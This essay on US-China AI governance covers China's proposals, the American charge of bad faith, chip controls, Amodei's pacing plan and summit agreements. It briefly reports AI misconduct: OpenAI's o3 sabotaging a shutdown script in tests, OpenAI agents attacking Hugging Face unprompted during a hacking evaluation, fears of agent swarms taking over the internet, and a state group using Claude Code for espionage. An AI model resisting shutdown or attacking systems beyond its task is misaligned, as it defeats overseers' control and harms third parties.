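The closest thing to a slowdown happened at Google. In April 2018, the month of China's proposal, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. In June, Google decided not to renew its contract. No evidence connects the protest to China, whose technology companies faced no comparable employee protest. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

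## China's proposals for global AI rules and the American charge of bad faith

Rules based on China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons would have limited almost nothing that China or the United States wanted to build. Since 2023 China has also proposed rules for AI in general, including the civilian models in which American companies lead. Some American critics think China would break these rules while the United States obeyed them.

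### From the 2023 initiative to a new organization in Shanghai

China published the first of these proposals, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in October 2023. It asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies, all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", share what they know and release AI on open-source terms. The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual terms for American alliances and sanctions. On safety, it proposes testing AI systems according to how risky they are.

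In July 2025 China followed this with an action plan, a few days after the White House released its own. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) lists infrastructure, applications, data quality and international cooperation among the plan's main themes. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China a year later to establish it.

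President Xi Jinping opened that month's World AI Conference with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American restrictions on technology. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

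### How much restraint the proposals contain

Government departments published more detailed plans on the day of the speech. One includes measures to widen access to data and computing power and promote open-source AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The table shows what the main clauses of all these proposals would do if countries followed them.

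| Clause | Where it appears | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI according to its risks | 2023 initiative | Restrains development a little, depending on the tests |
| Laws, monitoring and emergency response | Xi's 2026 speech | Restrains development a little, depending on each country's laws |
| Share knowledge and release AI on open-source terms | 2023 initiative | Spreads technology |
| Widen access to data and computing power | 2026 cooperation plan | Spreads technology |
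| No exclusive groups or unilateral coercive measures | 2023 initiative | Undermines export controls |
| No overstretching of national security | Xi's 2026 speech | Undermines export controls |

None of these clauses caps computing power, model capability or the speed of development. Even the safety clauses leave most decisions to each government. An ethics plan released the same day calls for countries to develop approaches suited to their own circumstances, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*. The cooperation plan's safety section proposes open platforms for sharing best practices, according to Fudan University's summary.

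A company could therefore follow all of China's proposals and still train as large a model as it liked. The clause on open source would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, because the leading American laboratories sell access to models they keep secret, while many Chinese companies already publish theirs. The proposals therefore somewhat favor China, but mostly by spreading American technology, and they would do little to slow American research.

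China also seems to want foreign customers for its AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Kendra Schaefer calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) also describes China's aims as competitive. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, recommends using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di's essay is evidence of commercial and political ambition, but it does not show that China plans to cheat on a treaty.

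### The argument that any agreement is a trap

Four days before Xi's speech, Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, published the strongest version of the American charge. Dodge and Hochberg reason roughly as follows:

1. The rule of law ensures that Americans mostly obey treaties, while the Communist Party can ensure that Chinese organizations don't. China knows this and "intends to cheat".
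2. China is behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so it gains if others slow down while it tries to speed up.
3. Inspectors can't check compliance. On a single day, the same model might do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins, with nothing visible to count.
4. An agreement would therefore restrain only the United States, which should deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

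Dodge and Hochberg also object that WAICO would spread technology, as Atoms for Peace did. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that program in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, but some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg expect WAICO to help China and its allies acquire AI in much the same way. This objection fits China's proposals better than the charge that China wants to slow everyone down.

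### Would China want everyone to slow down?

A general slowdown would not always help a follower. As the earlier examples showed, a freeze on computing power would keep China behind.

If Beijing mainly wanted to slow the United States, it had an excellent opportunity in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of a leading American laboratory, was calling for a slowdown, and many AI company employees had already petitioned for one. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China dismissed the American calls, even though its minister of state security had just warned that AI could threaten the country's political regime. Amodei's proposal also included tighter chip controls, so China may have been rejecting the terms rather than the idea. But none of China's published proposals offers a slowdown on different terms.

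Chinese companies also benefit from American progress. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa describes them as fast followers that expect to build on American work on safety and security. As in Gan's model, an American pause would leave them with less to copy.

### Inspecting chips and denying them

Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors cannot check computing power, models or engineers. Some technical proposals suggest that checking large data centers may be more feasible than they claim. Their alternative, denying China advanced chips, also depends on monitoring. American officials must know where the chips go, who rents them through cloud services and what happens to those already abroad, and inspectors would need much of the same information.

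The essay describes how badly the present controls work. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg want stricter enforcement, and argue that with good policies the American advantage in chips and related technology might last toward the upper end of a five-to-ten-year range.

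Export controls don't need China's consent, and controls that stop most chips are useful even if some get through. But these advantages aren't a reason to refuse every agreement, since a government can restrict chips and negotiate at the same time.

Dodge and Hochberg also pay little attention to dangers that both countries share. They cite a May 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude from such results that controlling the spread of advanced AI is extremely important, but they still recommend going as fast as possible. If such behavior became dangerous in more powerful systems, winning the race would not by itself protect Americans from it.

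### Versailles and the Soviet treaties

Dodge and Hochberg support their prediction with two historical comparisons. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union and designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew about many of the violations but lacked the will to act on them.

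Versailles is an awkward comparison because the winners of a war imposed its limits on Germany alone. Britain and France held back from rearming because of voters and budgets, not because their own laws forbade it. Still, the case shows that detecting violations is of little use without a response.

A closer parallel is the naval agreement that Britain and Germany signed in 1935, under which Germany promised to keep its fleet to 35 percent of British tonnage. Germany later told Britain that its new battleship Bismarck would weigh 35,000 tons, but it weighed more than 41,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in 1939. Better wording would not have saved the agreement, because the German government wanted war.

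Dodge and Hochberg also describe the Soviet record of compliance as extremely poor. The secret germ weapons program supports this claim, but compliance with some missile treaties was better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and American inspectors checked that it did. Those inspections ended in 2001. Russia later developed a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and the United States publicly accused it of a violation in 2014.

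Moscow cheated worst on a treaty with no inspectors and complied much better when Americans could count its missiles. This suggests that the first step of Dodge and Hochberg's argument depends heavily on the third, because a dishonest partner is much more dangerous if nobody can check what it does.

### China's record

No public document shows that China's leaders plan to sign an AI agreement and break it. Dodge and Hochberg infer the intention mainly from China's political system, its goals and its behavior in trade. They also cite a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group attacked about thirty targets and succeeded against roughly four. The campaign is good evidence of hostile activity, but it doesn't show that China broke a promise.

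China signed fewer arms limits than the superpowers did during the Cold War, so it had fewer opportunities to violate them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and a few years later a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for uranium-enrichment machines at a site closed to international inspectors. After an American protest, Beijing promised in 1996 not to assist uninspected sites. China has opened its chemical industry to inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device in 2020, which China denies.

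The closest precedent for an AI agreement may be a 2015 understanding between Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye observed a large drop in Chinese intrusions, but the drop had begun a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violations. The understanding had no inspectors and covered activity that is easy to hide, which would also be the main weaknesses of a loosely written AI pact.

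Critics have stronger evidence of bad faith in China's trade record. In 2012 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against China's restrictions on foreign payment companies. China changed its rules, but American Express did not receive a license to process domestic payments until 2020, by which time Chinese companies dominated the market. China also agreed in 2020 to buy an additional $200 billion of American exports over two years. It bought none of that additional amount, though the pandemic made this harder. However, China did remove its export quotas on rare earth metals after losing a WTO case in 2014.

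In trade disputes, a country can often benefit from protectionism just by delaying compliance. That makes them an imperfect guide to AI, but delay would be valuable in an AI race too. A country that began following a two-year pause only after eighteen months of excuses would gain a great deal without ever formally refusing to comply.

### China's rules at home

China does restrain its own AI companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to undergo a security assessment and register with the government. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31. American companies needed no such permission. Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label content made by AI.

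These rules contradict any broad claim that Chinese companies ignore AI regulation. The Party can enforce a limit if it wants to, perhaps more quickly than Congress and the courts could. But the 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, which is where a secret breach of a treaty on frontier AI would probably happen. Many of the requirements are meant to control political content, and in DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu describes China's requirements for the underlying models as modest.

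### America's record

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American institutions ruled out cheating on Cold War treaties. This is largely fair as a comparison with the Soviet Union, but it omits that the United States often leaves agreements openly. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It has announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement twice, and since 2017 it has blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019.

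Withdrawing openly is more honest than cheating, because the other side gets a warning. But a Chinese official considering a long pause also has to judge whether the next American president will continue it. If that seems unlikely, China has a reason to prepare for a breakout even if it would prefer to comply.

American enforcement also depends on the kind of agreement. Courts can't enforce an informal understanding between two presidents, and Congress would probably have to pass a law before a treaty could limit private laboratories. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). China's account of the meeting gave little more detail. A promise this vague would restrain American laboratories little more than Chinese ones.

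Some limits are also safe to keep even if the rival cheats. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists the agreement as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. But neither country would gain much by cheating, since a machine that started a nuclear war by mistake would endanger its owner too. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that China would honor a limit that put it at a disadvantage.

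### The Qiushi essay

China's warnings about AI became more dramatic in November 2026. In Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, 青原 (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. On November 27 the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

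Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others may read the essay as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence.

The Qiushi essay is some evidence against the idea that China talks about AI safety only to frighten foreigners. The Party uses Qiushi to tell its officials how to think about policy, so a warning there reaches people who could slow China's own AI development. But publishing an essay requires almost no sacrifice, so an opportunistic government could do it as easily as a sincere one. A Chinese limit on training dangerous models would be more convincing.

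The recommendations are also far milder than the warning. 青原 calls for red lines, better monitoring and emergency response, but not for a slowdown. The essay attacks repeated rounds of export controls and advises countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These recommendations fit poorly with a plan to trick the United States into stopping, and they would do little to prevent the catastrophe that the essay describes.

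Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had become a higher priority in Beijing but was still tied up with geopolitical competition. Sheehan told Thompson in 2026 that Americans debating AI treat every development as a clue to whether machines will soon match human intelligence, while China's leaders mostly see AI as a way to improve many industries. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, notes that Xi's July speech was the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control over AI specifically, but doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese leaders may be sincerely worried about AI's risks, but not enough to slow its development.

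### Fear of the rival as an argument against regulation

The charge of bad faith also has uses inside the United States. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians exploit fear of a foreign rival to defeat safety rules at home. The paper calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States might otherwise lose to China. The Senate later removed it from the bill.

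Abiri disputes the three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice. A lead won through deregulation won't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Regulation need not slow companies much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. And deregulation makes every country less secure, because it makes it easier for criminals to use AI and for companies to build systems they can't control. Both countries face these dangers if each government removes its rules because the other might.

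In reply to the first point, supporters of racing can reasonably argue that even a short lead can be valuable if the leader uses it well. Dodge and Hochberg mention an unreleased Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in April 2026. The company gave selected defenders early access. A few months may be enough to repair a bank's software before a rival can attack it. Rapid copying also weakens the case for regulating American companies alone, because the same dangerous abilities may soon appear in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

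Abiri's second point is persuasive for testing, disclosure and liability rules, which can make AI safer without delaying it for long. It is less persuasive for pacing, whose purpose is delay. A government worried about Chinese cheating could therefore adopt the testing, disclosure and liability rules on its own, and make any slowdown depend on what it could verify in China.

People who warn about China may also gain from the warning. An AI company that opposes a safety law has good reason to tell Congress that China will ignore similar rules, whether or not the company believes it. The warning may still be true, just as Xi's concern about losing control of AI may be sincere even though China has a commercial interest in WAICO.

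## American calls to slow AI and the Chinese charge of bad faith

When the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the United States had been restricting China's supply of advanced chips for almost four years. Those restrictions are probably the main reason Beijing doubted the call.

### Four years of chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses, which it would normally refuse, to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories produce them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had stated the purpose publicly three weeks earlier, when he said the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

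The first rules covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The Commerce Department banned these versions too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

President Trump's administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's computing power, in return for a 25 percent share. Rules issued in January 2026 capped the sales at half of what American customers bought. Sales of Nvidia's newer chips to China remained banned.

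In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could license and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries' data centers. Singapore-based Megaspeed provided them with computing power this way, and investigators suspect it of also diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports.

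Days later the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced American chips to companies based in China. Data centers abroad now need a license to use these chips if they provide "significant" computing power to such companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

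Sullivan's speech gives Beijing reason to be suspicious, but a government determined to hold China back above all else would not have allowed H200 sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. The people shaping American policy have disagreed over whether to deny China chips or sell them.

### The campaign to pace the frontier

The pacing campaign began inside the AI companies. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), employees petitioned Washington in July 2026 for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September. The signatories asked for ways to slow down and to prove they had done so, rather than for an immediate slowdown.

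On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account of the month's debate with this resignation. Dario Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is a July incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thinks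 an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies use the time for safety research.

His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
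2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

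Amodei combined the plan with demands aimed at China. Besides the ban on chip and machine sales, he asked Washington to stop smuggling and end Chinese companies' remote access to data centers abroad, Stan reports. He also wanted action against *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. By July it was telling Washington that unauthorized distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

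Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call to slow down. But Leicht pointed out a few days later that the industry hadn't agreed on what "paced" development meant. It could mean limiting what models can do, how much computing power goes into new ones, or how a company divides its resources between research and serving customers. Without an agreed definition, a company could support pacing in general while objecting to every version that would slow its own work.

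### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the most advanced models. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

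He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research stronger ones. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed caps on how far AI may exceed human ability.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors had not promised to wait. The delay still gave those competitors six weeks to get ahead of Anthropic.

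### The Chinese reading

Chinese officials rejected the September proposal within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan notes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

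Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, told the Global Times that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, saw a contradiction in Amodei's position, because Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but also wanted restrictions that would slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

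Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), made the bluntest accusation. He thought Chinese progress had made American companies nervous, and predicted that none of them would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Dodge and Hochberg accuse China of wanting almost exactly the same thing. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, turned that suspicion back on Americans, saying they assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others.

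These speakers were commenting for a state-backed newspaper and may not represent what Chinese leaders say in private. Singer expects the official position to depend on circumstances. Beijing might reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### What the plan asks of each country

Amodei says openly that he wants to keep the American lead. In his first essay, he promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which raises the question of who would have to make concessions.

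| Part of the plan | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Let outsiders see their work | Nothing at first |
| Coordination among democracies | Accept common standards and slower progress | Nothing |
| Global coordination | Accept what governments agree | Accept what governments agree |
| Chip controls | Nvidia and toolmakers lose sales | Lose chips, tools and rented computing power |
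| Action against distillation | Guard their models more closely | Lose a cheap way to catch up |

Ma's description doesn't fit the first two steps, which would slow American companies before Chinese ones. If nothing else changed, those steps would help China catch up sooner. An executive who only wanted to hold China back could have asked for chip controls alone.

The controls are meant to keep China from catching up while American companies slow down. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, explains the reasoning of Anthropic and like-minded officials. They argue that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits at home, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. Their case for domestic limits therefore also supports tougher restrictions abroad.

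The size of each sacrifice also matters. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would raise America's advantage in computing power from about six times China's to twelve times in 2027. Computing power isn't the same as speed, so this can't be compared exactly with a six-week delay. But the burden Amodei wants to place on China looks much heavier than the one Anthropic has accepted so far, and even an equal slowdown would lengthen the time China needs to catch up.

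The law he proposes would bind American companies much more tightly, but Congress hasn't passed it. A Chinese official would therefore see chip restrictions already in force but few limits on how fast American companies can develop AI.

The evidence suggests that Amodei wants both safety and advantage, and that he isn't hiding the second aim. He defended chip controls well before he called for a slowdown. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, he said that worrying about a race and supporting controls "aren't really opposed", and that he was particularly worried about a contest between equally matched countries. In a 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that engaging China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States has defended its advantage in computing power.

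In Maurer's terms, this is arms control for advantage. Nothing public suggests that Amodei plans to break a limit he asks others to accept, so it is not evidence of an insincere commitment. His motives may also include profit, because Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. The speed limits would cost Anthropic money, though less if they also applied to OpenAI and Google.

The Global Times experts argued that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. That makes the charge hard to disprove, since neither supporting nor opposing a slowdown would count as evidence against it. Selling chips to China would, and Washington has allowed some sales.

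*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises a stronger objection to Amodei's plan. Bauschard, an American writer on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if its rival were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. He also asks why Americans assume they would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage, when the same essay warns that such systems could escape human control. Amodei would presumably answer that pacing provides time to solve the control problem. That answer works only if China doesn't respond to a widening gap by cutting corners, which is how followers behave in several of the models of AI races.

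### American opponents

The American government did not adopt the call to slow down. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that the country would lose its edge to China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent, by contrast, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they created, though he also thought it important to stay ahead.

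David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He was accusing Anthropic of much the same selfishness as Ma had, in this case of using regulation to protect itself from competitors, which would likely hurt smaller American companies, among others. Huang and others in the industry objected to the chip controls because they thought the controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and end its dependence on American ones.

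The administration has accepted some of Amodei's ideas. He writes that a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The November rule on renting chips also did much of what he had asked for in September, though the Megaspeed scandal probably influenced its timing more than he did.

By early December the United States had therefore adopted more of Amodei's proposals for restraining China than of his proposals for restraining American companies. Amodei wanted both, and the government had its own reasons for choosing, so this wasn't a coordinated plan. But from Beijing, the result looks close to what Ma predicted.

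### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their September meeting in Washington came less than two weeks after Amodei's essay and was the first chance to discuss a slowdown at the highest level.

The United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Fortune, 2026) reports that China's shorter statement confirmed both and mentioned a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

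If AI agents that had escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could use an incident channel to explain what had happened before Beijing concluded that the attack was deliberate. Neither country has to give up any capability to set up such a channel, so neither gains much by cheating.

The summit set no limits on AI development. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved. Amodei welcomed the incident channel, but it belongs to the easiest part of his third step.

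In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent's example of the "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned the next day was an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

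This goes further than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, because it covers other military action too. But Bessent described no way to check compliance, and an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is arguably "involved". Bessent added that competition would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

The chip dispute was also closely tied to ordinary trade at the summits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the September meeting extended a trade truce until January 10, 2027. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. On November 23, after the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies or affiliates to its trade blacklist.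 Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the truce's future still undecided.

### Trading the threat of restrictions for a mutual slowdown

In October, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed a different use for American pressure. They argue that China won't accept permanent second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to "throttle" it and use the threat to get a deal that restrains both countries. The most obvious way to throttle China would be to withhold chips.

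Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose China values the possible outcomes as follows:

- Racing under the present restrictions is worth 3.
- A mutual slowdown that leaves it a fair chance of catching up is worth 2.
- Racing under much tighter restrictions is worth 1, since it might still succeed with its own chips.
- A slowdown that fixes it in second place is worth 0.

At present China would refuse both a fair, mutual slowdown and one that left it permanently in second place, and would keep racing. If it believed that refusing would bring much tighter restrictions, it would accept the mutual slowdown but still reject permanent second place. India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that Goldstein and Salib are right that a rising power will reject permanent inferiority.

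An exchange of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose differs from Amodei's plan mainly in what happens to the controls. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line" on them. In the exchange, the United States has to offer China something better than the throttling it threatens. That makes the offer more attractive to Beijing but less acceptable to Americans who consider the controls their best protection if China cheats.

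The strength of the threat depends on how much China needs American chips. Rhodium Group compares two American policies for 2030. The looser one lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies. The stricter one blocks renting, smuggling and H200 sales. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than China under each policy.

| American policy | China's chip industry grows slowly | China's chip industry grows quickly |
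|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

The stricter policy reduces China's computing power relative to America's by about 70 percent if China's chip industry grows slowly, and by 40 percent if it grows quickly. Beijing's best response to the threat is therefore to build more chip factories. It is already doing so, and the threat gives it another reason to hurry. The United States would probably get better terms if it negotiated sooner rather than later.

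China can also make threats, because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for electric motors and many weapons. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In October Beijing announced broad new controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. By the end of the month, both governments had agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year. American officials were still asking for normal rare earth shipments in September 2026. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either of its two policies.

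That confrontation ended in a truce, but neither side made a lasting concession. A threat over AI would have to force a much larger concession, and China would know from experience that the United States might back down.

China would also have to believe that the pressure would stop once it agreed. A president can promise to relax chip controls, but the next one can restore them, and Congress may act sooner. The House has passed a bill to restrict remote access to American chips, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for sales to China. The threat of tighter controls gives Beijing no reason to sign if it expects them either way.

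The United States might reduce the problem by renting chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them. It could let the companies use American data centers during the slowdown and cut off their access if China broke the agreement, whereas it couldn't disable chips it had already sold. Americans would then have less to fear from Chinese cheating. But Chinese companies would depend on a government that had just threatened to hold them back, and they might prefer slower chips of their own.

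## Covert Chinese campaigns against American data centers

China could also narrow the American lead in computing power without a treaty, by encouraging Americans to block the data centers that house the chips. In 2026, investigators at OpenAI, the social media platform X and the research firm Graphika found fake accounts, apparently run from China, that posted against data centers. Some politicians and investors went further and claimed that China was paying for the opposition.

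### Why data centers are a natural target

A large AI data center can use as much electricity as a city. It needs land, a connection to the power grid and usually the approval of local officials, who answer to nearby residents. Those residents live with the noise and worry about their electricity bills, while the AI's users are spread around the world. Chinese residents have far fewer ways to stop a project that their government wants, so the United States could not easily use the same tactic in return.

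Opposition to data centers grew quickly. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites two polls by the climate news site Heatmap. Voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center built near them, but by May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor. In early August, a University of Pennsylvania survey found 61 percent opposed to new local data centers, up 12 points from February and March, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*.

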